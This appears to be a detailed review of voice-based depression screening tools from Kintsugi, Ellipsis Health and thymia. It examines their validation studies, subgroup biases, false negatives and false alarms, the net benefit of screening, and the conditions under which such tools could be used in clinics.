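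Of the 85,530 volunteers who enrolled, 64,058 had already failed the eligibility checks, which removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent surveys. Another 6,574, or 31% of those who passed, had unusable audio. Overall, only about 55 of every 100 eligible volunteers would have received a clear answer, so a clinic would need a plan for the other 45.

Just over 45% of the participants reached the PHQ-9 cutoff, whereas the paper puts the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. The reported precision of 69% therefore applies only to groups where a similar share of people reach the cutoff. With the same error rates, precision would be 23% at a prevalence of 10%.

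The paper doesn't mention a third group for a final test, so the researchers may have chosen the two thresholds using the same people whose results they report. This probably makes little difference with about 1,600 depressed participants, though it would be a serious flaw with only a dozen.

The results for men and women are more worrying:

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
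| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 0.43 |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 0.43 |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 0.50 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 77.5% | 0.45 |
| Black or African American | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.48 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% | 68.6% | 0.49 |
| White | 70.7% | 72.8% | 0.44 |

The tool missed about four in ten depressed men and a quarter of depressed women. Chance doesn't explain this difference, because its confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 20 percentage points. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few men (27%), or that the model learned to associate a masculine voice with lower risk. The identical J values favour the second explanation, because they suggest that voice is about equally informative in both sexes. The widths of the confidence intervals also imply that about 48% of the women and 37% of the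 men reached the cutoff, and a model could learn the association from a difference like that.

According to the supplement by Mazur and colleagues, the model's inputs also include a speaker embedding. This is a list of 512 numbers designed to tell voices apart, and it probably reflects sex and age too. It can't cause speaker leakage if each person is in only one set, as the supplement states.

The supplement also gives PHQ-9 scores for the people the tool misclassified. False positives averaged 6.1, so many had mild symptoms. False negatives averaged 14.2, with a median of 13, so at least half of the missed cases were three or more points above the cutoff of 10. The questionnaire's imprecision near the cutoff can't account for most of these misses.

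These figures all measure agreement with the PHQ-9. If the PHQ-9 has its usual error rates and its errors are independent of the tool's, the tool's sensitivity for major depression would be about 65% and its specificity about 67%. Three of the five authors work for Kintsugi and hold equity in it. The other two, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, declare no conflicts.

### The model and scores that Kintsugi released

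Kintsugi closed in early 2026. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder Chang announced that the company would release its work to the public. The release includes the newer voice model that Wiley and colleagues tested on pregnant women. The model's developers describe it in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026).

The tool's training and test data consisted of 64,828 recordings, totalling 863 hours, from about 35,000 people in all 50 US states. Participants spoke for one to three minutes about an everyday topic, such as a favourite holiday or sport, which makes for a harder and more useful test than asking about their mood. The median PHQ-9 score was 7, so fewer than half reached the cutoff.

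The developers report a sensitivity and specificity of 71% on about 5,000 new speakers. Both figures are averages over two tasks, detecting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more (the usual cutoff) and detecting a score of 15 or more. For each task, they chose the decision threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on the test data. With this many people, choosing the threshold this way should inflate the results only slightly.

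Abramenko and colleagues state that no speaker appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. But the sets contain 23,743, 6,047 and 5,353 people, which adds up to 35,143, while the stated total is 34,457. Either a count is wrong or up to 686 people are in more than one set. Even an overlap of that size would affect only a minority of the test speakers, so it could not explain the whole result.

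A larger uncertainty is whether the model responds to the voice or to the words. The developers say it works without relying on linguistic content, but it builds on Whisper, a network trained to transcribe speech, whose internal activations have to preserve information about words. In an early comparison, two versions of Whisper had AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.668, while two networks trained to recognise speakers had 0.640 and 0.630. Abramenko and colleagues plausibly attribute much of this gap to Whisper having been trained on more speech, but access to the words could also contribute.

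The developers' experiments with transcripts show that words help detect depression even when people talk about everyday topics. A text-only model had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.740 for their first audio-only model and 0.771 for an improved one. They then trained a later audio-only model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" that included the text model. The later model may therefore have learned to pick up on vocabulary or topic, even though it receives only sound. Wiley and colleagues' results fit this, since the released model did worst when every woman read the same passage, although reading also changes how people speak.

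The improved audio model's gain comes from a training rule that penalizes different scores for two clips of the same voice. The rule makes sense here because each person made all their recordings within minutes, but for the same reason the data can't show whether a score changes when a person's depression does. The card for the *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* lists "continuous monitoring" as an intended use, but testing that use would require recordings of the same people over weeks or months.

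Outsiders can now check some of this. Kintsugi's *dam-dataset* contains model scores for 8,113 validation recordings and 7,034 test recordings. It also lists each speaker's answers to every PHQ-9 question, age, gender, ethnicity, state and income, along with the prompt and estimates of audio quality. Anyone can therefore:

- calculate sensitivity and specificity at a chosen PHQ-9 cutoff and threshold,
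- compare results across groups, topics and recording conditions,
- see how far the errors lie from the cutoff,
- look for speakers who appear in both the validation and test sets.

The audio is not public, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the scores, check for overlap with the training set or test how the words spoken affect the scores. The released scores also cover only 73% of the recordings in the two sets. The only documented reason for leaving out a recording is that it contained less than 30 seconds of actual speech. Depression can make people pause more and say less, which makes their recordings more likely to fall below that minimum.

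Users of the model also have to set their own thresholds. The defaults in Kintsugi's *dam / config.py* maximize macro-F1 on the company's validation set, so they suit a group with the same mix of severity. The raw scores are not PHQ-9 points. In the public discussion *How to un-normalized unquantized predictions*, started by the user rfbrito, the developers explain that the scores of people with similar PHQ-9 totals overlap substantially.

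The release is valuable mainly because other groups can run the model on their own recordings. Its AUROC of about 0.71 on the two DAIC datasets is lower than on Kintsugi's own data but clearly above chance, unlike its result against the PHQ-8 in pregnancy. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) gave the model's estimates and standard voice measurements to a group of language-model agents that score E-DAIC interviews. Removing all the voice information lowered accuracy on the 56 test participants from 80.4% to 78.6%, a difference of one person. The agents already had the transcripts, so this is weak evidence of how well the voice model works alone.

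### The missing comparison with clinical interviews

Kintsugi also planned to test its tool against a better reference standard, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), which is a semistructured diagnostic interview. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes this planned comparison in up to 1,000 adults. An earlier study, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, had 132 participants, some of whom filled in the questionnaires before the interview and others after it.

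*Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the company's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, states that a double-blind study validated the tool against the SCID-5 diagnostic interview. The slides don't give the tool's sensitivity or specificity. One slide mentions 75% for both measures, but as a lower bound for a hypothetical model that agreed perfectly with the interview. The trial listing still shows the study as enrolling, and no results appear to have been published.

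The same slide gives a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5, apparently to argue that the interview itself is unreliable. The DSM-5 field trials reported the same kappa, but they used unstructured interviews. If the slide's figure comes from those trials, it probably understates the SCID-5's reliability.

### Ellipsis Health and Highmark's recorded calls

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested Ellipsis Health's tool on calls that Highmark Health, a US health insurer and care provider, had already recorded between its case managers and members. During each call, the case manager asked the PHQ-9 questions aloud. The researchers used the PHQ-8 total as the label.

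After exclusions, the researchers analyzed 2,007 of the 2,086 recordings reported in the abstract, one per member. They used 1,336 for development and kept 671 as a blind set. Ellipsis received the blind recordings without the PHQ scores and had to submit its predictions before seeing the scores. This is a strong design because the company could not adjust the model to fit those scores.

The tool combines an acoustic model with a language model that reads the transcript. These are its results on the blind set:

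| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity and specificity where the two are equal | 72% |
| Mean absolute error | 4.06 points |
| Concordance correlation (1 means perfect agreement with the actual totals) | 0.54 |

The 72% is less blind than the AUROC, because finding the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal requires the labels. Scores in the blind set had a standard deviation of 6.0, so predicting the average for everyone would give an error of nearly 5 points. The tool's error of 4.06 points is only a modest improvement on that.

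#### What the redaction leaves in

Annotators read the case managers' side of each transcript and marked where the PHQ-9 questions occurred. The team then deleted those parts of the text and covered the matching audio with white noise. Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that the software sometimes failed to separate the two speakers properly and that this affected the removal of the questionnaire, so some answers may have remained.

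Even perfect redaction would leave in the rest of the conversation, which is about the member's health. In the blind set, 84% of the calls were with behavioural health case managers, who are licensed mental health providers. Members presumably talked about their mood, medication and therapy elsewhere in the call. A tool that supports such calls can reasonably use this information, but the results don't show how well it would detect depression in a call about knee surgery, for example. The 110 blind calls with other case managers had a lower concordance correlation (0.46 compared with 0.55), but this group is small.

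The language model also received the words of the case manager, who had heard every answer by the end of the questionnaire. If someone reported severe symptoms or thoughts of self-harm, the case manager's next questions would probably be about safety or treatment, and those fall outside the marked section. The model could use these questions as a shortcut, similar to the one Burdisso and colleagues found in DAIC-WOZ. Using only the part of each call before the questionnaire would show how much this matters.

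#### Subgroup figures that can't all be right

Karlin and colleagues report that the tool performed consistently across groups. In the blind set, all eleven subgroups by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability have an AUROC of 0.81 and a sensitivity and specificity of 72%. The smallest subgroup has 51 people, and chance alone would typically shift its AUROC by about 0.06. The concordance correlation, however, ranges from 0.44 to 0.61 across the same subgroups.

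The tables most likely repeat the overall AUROC in every column. If so, the study contains no evidence on whether the tool's AUROC is similar for men and women or for older and younger members. The concordance figures do vary plausibly and are lowest among the most socially vulnerable members. Data on race and ethnicity were not available.

The researchers also looked at 42 development calls in which the model and the PHQ-8 differed by at least two severity categories. Clinicians who listened without knowing either result agreed with the model twice as often as with the PHQ-8. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the label. But the clinicians and the model judged the same redacted conversations, so a member who concealed symptoms on the call could mislead both.

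### thymia's Bayesian network

*A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction from voice* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 30,135 speakers. The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas to include enough people with a past diagnosis. Participants read a fable aloud and then described their mood over the past two weeks, for about a minute each.

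The system first uses small neural networks to estimate whether each of eight depression symptoms and seven anxiety symptoms is present. Each symptom has three networks, one for the sound and timing of the reading, one for the sound of the answer about mood and one for the words of that answer. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, then combines the estimates to calculate the chance of depression and of anxiety. For sleep problems, the three separate estimates had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.68, and the combined estimate had one of 0.71. Finally, the researchers recalibrated the probabilities on data from 6,325 other people.

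A clinician can also correct the system. If someone is sleeping badly because they are caring for a sick relative, the clinician can disconnect that symptom and recalculate the result. The paper illustrates this with an invented case but doesn't test whether such corrections improve accuracy.

The tool's AUROC for depression was 0.842 on a test set of people recruited later. Its predicted probabilities were well calibrated, differing from the observed rates by about 2 percentage points on average. At a threshold of 0.5, the published likelihood ratios imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87%, so the tool missed roughly four in ten depressed people.

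The definition of depression makes this test easier than the other two. Norbury and colleagues counted people as depressed only if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 and also reported a past mental health diagnosis, and as not depressed only if they scored below 10 and reported no such diagnosis. The main result excludes everyone else, which leaves 1,489 of the 2,431 people in the test set. The excluded 39% include people with a high score but no past diagnosis, who are the most important people for a screening programme to find.

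The researchers reply that both groups still cover a good range of severity. They also tried a definition based only on current symptoms, which required at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and got an AUROC of 0.852. This partly answers the objection, but it isn't the same as separating everyone at a score of 10. Across a wider range of people, predicted severity correlated at 0.55 with the PHQ-8 total, which accounts for about 30% of the variation.

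The speaking task matters too, because a question about mood over the past two weeks closely resembles the questionnaire. Using only the words of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.783, as did using only the sound of both recordings. The sound therefore appears informative, although its embeddings may preserve some of the words. Low mood was the easiest symptom to detect (0.801), while agitation or slowing was harder (0.714) despite having the most obvious link to speech.

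The results here vary slightly between groups, as expected in real data, unlike the Highmark subgroup figures. The AUROC was 0.838 for women and 0.828 for men, and 0.850 for White participants and 0.840 for others. It was also almost the same for participants with and without a chronic health condition. For anxiety, though, the tool detected a noticeably larger share of the women who had it than of the men who did.

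### The three studies side by side

| | Mazur and colleagues (Kintsugi) | Karlin and colleagues (Ellipsis) | Norbury and colleagues (thymia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Social media volunteers | Insurance members in case management | Paid research volunteers, with quotas |
| Speech | "How was your day?" | Health calls, questionnaire removed | A fable and a description of recent mood |
| What the tool uses | Sound | Sound and words | Sound and words |
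| Label for depression | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 of 10 or more, asked aloud | PHQ-8 of 10 or more and a past diagnosis |
| Depressed in the test | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Left out of the main result | 21% indeterminate | None for uncertainty | 39% with a mixed label |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.44 | about 0.47 |
| Authors' ties | Three of five at Kintsugi | Include staff of Ellipsis and its partner Highmark | Five founders or employees and one paid consultant |
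| Closeness to real use | Low | Highest, but on old recordings | Low |

The J values are similar and match the 0.45 of Ishikawa and Duke's best E-DAIC model, but they don't show that the tools are equally good, because they were tested differently. Kintsugi's figure would drop to about 0.36 if indeterminate results counted as cleared, Ellipsis used conversations about mental health, and thymia removed people with conflicting labels. Kintsugi's test had the speaking task least favourable to the tool, and Ellipsis's had the least favourable selection of people.

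Three companies using different models found a signal of depression in the speech of people who were new to their systems. Their samples were large, and the confidence intervals are too narrow for chance to explain these findings. The null result from Bridge2AI therefore doesn't mean that speech contains no information about depression.

Recruiting more participants of the same kind would mainly make the estimates more precise. Doubling Kintsugi's sample would narrow the interval around its sensitivity from about ±2 percentage points to about ±1.5, but the study would still rely on a questionnaire instead of a diagnosis, miss people who ignore advertisements for depression research, and lack results for the unusable recordings. A study of a few hundred consecutive patients in an ordinary clinic would be more informative than another 10,000 volunteers if each patient had a semistructured interview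 and the tool's threshold were fixed in advance. Recording the patients again after treatment could also show whether their scores change with their depression or reflect lasting features of their voices.

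## Working out what missed cases and false alarms do to the people screened

The number of patients who get a wrong result depends on a tool's error rates and on how common depression is in the clinic that uses it. The Kintsugi study by Mazur and colleagues gives realistic figures, with a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

### Outcomes per 1,000 people

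Applied to 1,000 people who get a clear result, these rates give:

| | 10% depressed | 30% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found | 71 | 214 |
| Depressed people missed | 29 | 86 |
| False alarms | 239 | 186 |
| People correctly cleared | 661 | 514 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 23% | 54% |
| Share of cleared people who are depressed | 4% | 14% |

At 10% prevalence, the tool raises more than three false alarms for each depressed person it finds. A positive result raises someone's chance of being depressed from 10% to 23%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%. At 30% prevalence, a positive result is right slightly more than half the time, but the tool misses three times as many depressed people. One in seven of those it clears is depressed, a higher risk than an untested person has at 10% prevalence. A negative result should therefore reassure a patient much less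 where depression is common.

The PHQ-9 makes mistakes too. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update) (2025)* estimates that among 100 people, it would find 9 who are depressed, miss 2, raise 13 false alarms and correctly clear 76. These figures assume a prevalence of 11% and treat a diagnostic interview as correct. If the voice tool's errors are independent of the PHQ-9's, then at 10% prevalence, judged against the same kind of interview, it would miss about 35 people per 1,000 screened and raise about 300 false alarms, compared with 15 and 135 for the PHQ-9.

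A clinic might use the voice tool to decide who should fill in the PHQ-9. In the 10% column, 310 people would get the form, and it would remove all 239 false alarms because the PHQ-9 is the reference standard in that column. The other 690 would skip a form that takes about two minutes, which would save about 23 hours of patients' time, but the clinic would miss 29 people whom the form would have flagged. The time saved doesn't justify those missed cases if the clinic could give everyone the form, but the tool could still help in places where nobody hands the form out.

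### Comparison with care as it is

A missed case leaves a person worse off only if someone would otherwise have noticed their depression. Usual care identifies only about half of patients with major depression, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update on Clinical Guidelines* reports that primary care fails to recognise or misidentifies up to 60% of cases.

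Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed and that clinicians would recognise 50 of them unaided. If the tool is equally likely to flag the patients they recognise and those they overlook, its effect depends on what clinicians do with a negative result:

| What the clinic does | Depressed people found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Usual care without the tool | 50 |
| Usual care, plus an assessment of everyone the tool flags | 86 |
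| An assessment of flagged patients only, with no further questions for the rest | 71 |

Even in the last row, the clinic finds more depressed people than before. But 14 of the 50 whom clinicians would have recognised now go unnoticed because the tool cleared them. The figure in the middle row could be anywhere from 71 to 100, depending on whether the tool mostly flags the obvious cases or the overlooked ones.

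The false alarms look worse in this comparison. Among patients without a known diagnosis, the group screening is meant for, the tool finds 36 people with depression and wrongly flags 239 others, so only 13% of its flags in this group are correct.

### What a missed case can lead to

A depressed person who gets a negative result may conclude that their exhaustion has some other cause. Their doctor may see the same result and not ask about mood. Treatment could then start months later or never, and any suicidal thoughts could go unnoticed.

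Some of these steps are well documented, though not as effects of screening. Treatment is often delayed even when no tool is used. According to the USPSTF, only 35% of US adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset. Untreated depression interferes with daily life and is associated with heart disease and earlier death.

Trials also give an idea of how much benefit a missed patient loses by going untreated. In primary care, psychotherapy lowers symptoms by 0.42 standard deviations on average, and the antidepressant fluoxetine lowers them by 0.23 in trials across all settings. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, these effects are about 2.5 and 1.4 points. The average loss is modest, though some people would have gained much more.

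There is very little evidence on false reassurance. Of the screening trials the USPSTF reviewed, only one was designed to evaluate harms. That trial, which involved 462 patients who had recently given birth, reported no adverse events. Across the other trials, screening did not seem to make outcomes worse, but group averages could easily hide harm to the few people who got a false negative.

Mazur and colleagues consider the risk from false negatives minimal, because their tool is meant to support clinicians and misses about as many people as other screening tools do. They also cite estimates that under 4% of primary care visits include depression screening, so most of the people the tool misses would not have been screened anyway. This argument fails if clinicians rely on a negative result instead of asking about mood, because some patients would then be worse off than they are now.

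Suicide is the most serious possible consequence of a missed case. The USPSTF reports that 83% of people who die by suicide visited primary care in the previous year, while only 24% had any mental health diagnosis on record in the month before their death. It is unclear whether screening at those visits would have helped, because the task force found too little evidence to say whether screening for suicide risk does more good than harm. The only trial of such screening followed 443 people for two weeks and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts.

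Finding people at risk also doesn't guarantee that they can be helped. One trial enrolled 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts indicated a raised risk. Care management did not reduce suicide attempts, and a brief online skills course was followed by more attempts than usual care. So nobody can calculate how many deaths a more sensitive tool would prevent.

The PHQ-9 includes a direct question about suicidal thoughts, so a clinician can respond to that answer whatever the total score. A single score for the voice doesn't give the clinician that information. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a summary of an advisory committee meeting, lists delayed detection of a crisis among the key risks of digital diagnostic devices.

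### Whom the tools miss

The people a tool misses may have something in common. In *ParaCalib*, a system published in October 2026, one language model describes how each utterance sounds, and another turns the description into ratings of features such as pauses and vocal energy. A small classifier then combines the ratings. The developers trained the classifier five times and looked for DAIC-WOZ test participants whom it repeatedly misclassified.

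The depressed people the system consistently missed had an average of 66 usable utterances, compared with 119 for those it reliably found. The system drops an utterance if its description is too vague to rate, but this removed only 6% of the test utterances, so most of the gap must come from how much people said or how the transcripts divided their speech.

Depression can make people say less, which gives the classifier less speech to analyze and could cause it to miss them. Developers can guard against this by withholding a negative result when a recording contains too little speech, as long as they still count those people when they report sensitivity.

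The evidence for this pattern comes from very few people. The test set had 47 participants, 14 of them depressed. The published rates imply 16 misses over the five runs, so no more than three people can have been missed every time. The same calculation gives the errors at each level of severity:

| PHQ-8 score | People | Errors over five runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 22 | 19 false alarms | 17% |
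| 5 to 9 | 11 | 25 false alarms | 45% |
| 10 to 14 | 5 | 5 misses | 20% |
| 15 to 19 | 7 | 11 misses | 31% |
| 20 or more | 2 | none | 0% |

The false alarms are concentrated just below the cutoff. People whom the system consistently flagged in error averaged 6.4 on the PHQ-8, against 2.6 for those it reliably cleared. Many of them had some symptoms, so the label "not depressed" makes these errors look worse than they are. By contrast, 11 of the 16 misses involved people with moderately severe symptoms. That group had only seven people, so this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a tool's misses are mostly borderline cases.

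In a larger study, Mazur and colleagues found that Kintsugi's tool is less sensitive for men than for women, and for people aged 60 or over than for younger people. According to the USPSTF, men in the United States are more than three times as likely as women to die by suicide, and men's rate is highest after 65. A missed case could therefore be most dangerous in these groups, though it is unknown whether the particular men the tool misses are at high risk.

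### What a false alarm can lead to

Someone who is wrongly flagged may worry, start to think of themselves as ill, or begin treatment they don't need. Researchers tested these effects in DISCOVER, a randomized trial of online screening in Germany. According to *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, 4,878 people completed the screening, of whom 1,178 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year.

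A computer randomly assigned these 1,178 people to get no result, a standard message or a tailored one. Both messages told recipients that they had significant depressive symptoms, advised them to see a professional and explained the treatments. The tailored message also referred to the person's own symptoms and circumstances. Two to five days later, trained interviewers conducted structured diagnostic interviews by telephone, which identified the false positives.

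Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, compared harms among the 948 people who had followed the trial's procedures and answered at least one later survey:

| Outcome | No result | Tailored message | Standard message |
|---|---|---|---|
| More suicidal thoughts after 1 month | 6.4% | 8.1% | 12.3% |

| Other outcomes | Range across the three groups |
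|---|---|
| Diagnosed with depression within 6 months without meeting the criteria | 3.5% to 4.9% |
| Started treatment within 6 months without meeting the criteria | 7.2% to 8.3% |
| Clearly worse depression after 1 or 6 months | 2.0% to 6.8% |
| Clearly greater distress about symptoms after 1 or 6 months | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| More suicidal thoughts after 6 months | 6.8% to 13.1% |

None of the differences in the second table was statistically significant. People who never saw their result also received diagnoses and treatment without meeting the criteria, so screening can't account for all needless treatment. But the trial was too small to be conclusive. A rate of 4% is about 13 people in each group, so the feedback could have doubled the rate of wrong diagnoses without the researchers being able to detect it.

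The rise in suicidal thoughts after the standard message is worrying but uncertain. A rise meant an increase of at least one point on a single PHQ-9 question, and answers to that question can easily vary from month to month. Sikorski and colleagues also made 16 comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The trial also advised anyone who reported suicidal thoughts on more than half the days to seek help urgently, a safeguard that a voice score can't provide.

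DISCOVER provides no evidence on false reassurance, since only people who had screened positive took part. It also tested messages that people read alone at home. In a clinic, a doctor can correct a false alarm immediately, but can also prescribe treatment because of it.

Needless prescriptions carry a small risk. The USPSTF found that 0.7% of adults taking newer antidepressants in trials attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those taking a placebo. If a tenth of the 239 people with false alarms started such a drug and the same difference applied to them, there would be about one extra attempt for every 10,000 people screened. Nobody has measured the risk in people treated after a false alarm, so this is only a rough estimate.

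A false alarm can also leave another illness untreated if a doctor accepts the flag and attributes the person's fatigue and slow speech to depression.

The most certain burden is time. If each flagged person needs a 20-minute assessment, the clinic with 10% prevalence will spend 103 hours per 1,000 people screened, 80 of them on patients who are not depressed. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care worries that this time would be taken from patients with known mental health problems, who already struggle to get care. The amount of specialist time involved is open to dispute. In a comment included in a task force document (2025), a reviewer of the draft guideline objected that the vast majority of these patients would never be sent to a psychiatrist. Most of them would instead have a longer visit with their family doctor.

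### Results that reach an employer or insurer

An employer who sees a positive result has no reason to offer a diagnostic interview, and the employee may never learn of the result. At 10% prevalence, 77% of the people flagged would not be depressed, and they could lose a job or a promotion with no chance to correct the mistake. An insurer could likewise raise their premiums or refuse them cover.

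A correct result can do as much damage as a wrong one. In a clinic, a true positive may lead to treatment, but an employee whose employer learns of their depression may gain nothing from it. A more accurate tool would wrongly label fewer people but expose more of those who are depressed. People who know they could be exposed may avoid being recorded or change how they speak, which would make the test less accurate. The screening trials took place in health care and online, so they did not measure these harms.

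### Why two task forces disagree about screening

Finding more depressed people is useful only if they end up better off. The USPSTF and its Canadian counterpart reviewed the trials of questionnaire screening and reached opposite conclusions.

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults, including during pregnancy and after birth, and has moderate certainty that the benefit is moderate. Its review covered 17 trials with 18,437 participants, 93% of them women. Six months after screening, the odds of being depressed were 40% lower in the screened groups. If 15% of the unscreened group were depressed at that point, about 10% of the screened group would be. Among people who started with marked symptoms, the odds of recovery were 58% higher with screening, but average symptom scores did not improve significantly.

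Most of these programmes did more than screen, often providing care managers or other support. Only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened control group. In the other 13, everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only clinicians in the intervention group saw the answers. The task force acknowledges that the effect of screening is hard to separate from the effect of the extra care.

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommends against using a questionnaire with a cutoff to screen adults for depression. Of the three trials it relied on, one provided moderately certain evidence that screening has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the evidence from the other two was very uncertain. The recommendation does not cover people with a history of mental illness or those whose doctor suspects depression, and the task force still expects doctors to ask patients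 how they are.

The two groups count different trials and also treat costs differently. The USPSTF leaves the cost of a service out of its assessment. The Canadian group recommends against a service that is certain to use substantial resources and has no demonstrated benefit. Neither group had much direct evidence on harm, and the Canadian group based its concern about overdiagnosis on the questionnaire's error rates. The groups also disagree about screening during pregnancy and the year after birth, for which Lang, Colquhoun and colleagues (2022) gave a weaker recommendation against questionnaires in *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*.

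*The 'discontinuity hypothesis' of depression in later life* gives three reasons why a fairly accurate form could fail to improve health: many people who screen positive are already in treatment, screening is poor at identifying people whose depression has gone unrecognised, and treatment has only small effects in milder depression. The main results of DISCOVER also fit the Canadian view. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* reports that automated feedback neither reduced depression nor led to sufficient care.

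The American recommendation could still change. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes a meeting in November 2026. It was the first since March 2025 to take up recommendations and the first with eight new members. The agenda included perinatal depression but not depression screening for adults in general, so the 2023 statement still stands. Its grade B matters commercially because most US insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient.

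Judging by the trials, screening can help when a programme also provides treatment, but handing out results alone achieves little. The American recommendation doesn't automatically apply to voice tools, because the trials behind it used questionnaires, and a less sensitive tool would bring the same care to fewer people.

### Weighing the errors with net benefit

Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number:

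Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × w

TP and FP are the counts of true and false positives, n is the number of people screened, and the weight w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing one depressed person is as harmful as ten false alarms, w is 0.1.

Any tool has to do better than two simple policies. Assessing nobody has a net benefit of zero. Assessing everybody finds all the depressed people, at the price of an unnecessary assessment for everyone else. At 10% prevalence and with Kintsugi's error rates, these are the net benefits per 1,000 people:

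| One missed case counts as | Assess nobody | Assess those flagged | Assess everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms | 0 | −48 | −350 |
| 10 false alarms | 0 | 47 | 10 |
| 23 false alarms | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| 50 false alarms | 0 | 67 | 82 |

The 47 in the second row is the 71 depressed people the tool found minus a tenth of its 239 false alarms. Using the tool is therefore worth as much as finding 47 depressed people with no false alarms.

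The thresholds in the table follow from the counts per 1,000 people. Assessing everybody instead of only those flagged would find the 29 people the tool misses but add 661 unnecessary assessments, or 23 for each extra person found. The clinic should therefore assess everybody if it considers a missed case more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with assessing nobody, the tool finds 71 people and raises 239 false alarms, so it is worse than doing nothing if a missed case is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At 30% prevalence, the tool is the best choice if a missed case is between 0.9 and 6 times as bad as a false alarm.

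How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm depends on what a flag leads to. Ten false alarms may well be as bad as one missed case if each person flagged spends an hour with a psychiatrist. But if they only fill in a two-minute form, almost nobody would accept a missed case to spare 23 people the form, so the clinic should give it to everyone.

A less accurate tool could still have a higher total net benefit if it reaches more people. If an interview diagnosis is taken as the truth and a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, then at 10% prevalence the PHQ-9 has a net benefit of about 72 per 1,000 people who fill it in, and the voice tool about 35, again assuming independent errors. A voice tool that reached everybody would match a questionnaire that reached just under half of the patients. If only 55% of people got a clear answer from the tool, as in the Kintsugi study,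 it would match a questionnaire that reached about 27%. A voice tool could therefore do more good than the PHQ-9 in a clinic that rarely screens, but not in one where most patients already fill in the questionnaire.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every case the tool finds as a gain, including patients clinicians already know about. If clinicians recognise half of the depressed patients unaided, the tool adds only 36 cases, and its net benefit over usual care falls from 47 to 12 when a missed case counts as ten false alarms. If clinicians also stop asking about depression in patients the tool clears, the clinic finds only 21 more cases than it would without the tool, and the net benefit drops to about −3.

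It also assumes that everyone whose depression is detected benefits. If only 35% of these people got care, the usual share in the first year of illness, and the rest gained nothing, the original 47 would fall to about 1. Spending money on follow-up care could therefore do more good than spending the same amount on a slightly better classifier.

A single weight can't reflect differences between people either. The formula counts a missed patient who scores 10 on the PHQ-9 the same as one who is planning suicide, and a false alarm that causes a brief worry the same as one that leads to months of needless medication. It omits the price of the software and the loss of privacy for everyone recorded, including people the tool correctly clears. And because it adds up everyone's results, the same number of missed cases gives the same total whether they are split evenly between men and women or are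 mostly men.

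## Deciding whether a tool may be used, and under which conditions

A voice tool's error rates may be tolerable when it only prompts a clinician, who can ignore it, but not when its result alone determines who gets help. A clinic, insurer or regulator therefore has to decide what the tool is for before deciding how much evidence is enough.

### Four possible roles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasons in the same way. Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, explains that the data a company must supply depend on the device's function, on how far a clinician is involved and on what clinicians could use instead. For depression detection, that leads to roughly these demands:

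| Role | What a result leads to | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to a clinician | The clinician asks about mood | A trial in which clinicians with the tool recognise more cases, and don't ask less after a negative result |
| First stage before a questionnaire or interview | Only flagged people get the next test | Sensitivity against an interview in ordinary patients, at a fixed threshold, counting those with no clear answer |
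| Tracking one patient | The clinician reviews the treatment when the score changes | Recordings over weeks or months, with separate ratings of symptoms |
| Stand-alone screening | The person gets a result without a clinician | The evidence for a first stage, plus a trial of health outcomes and a tested response to suicidal thoughts |

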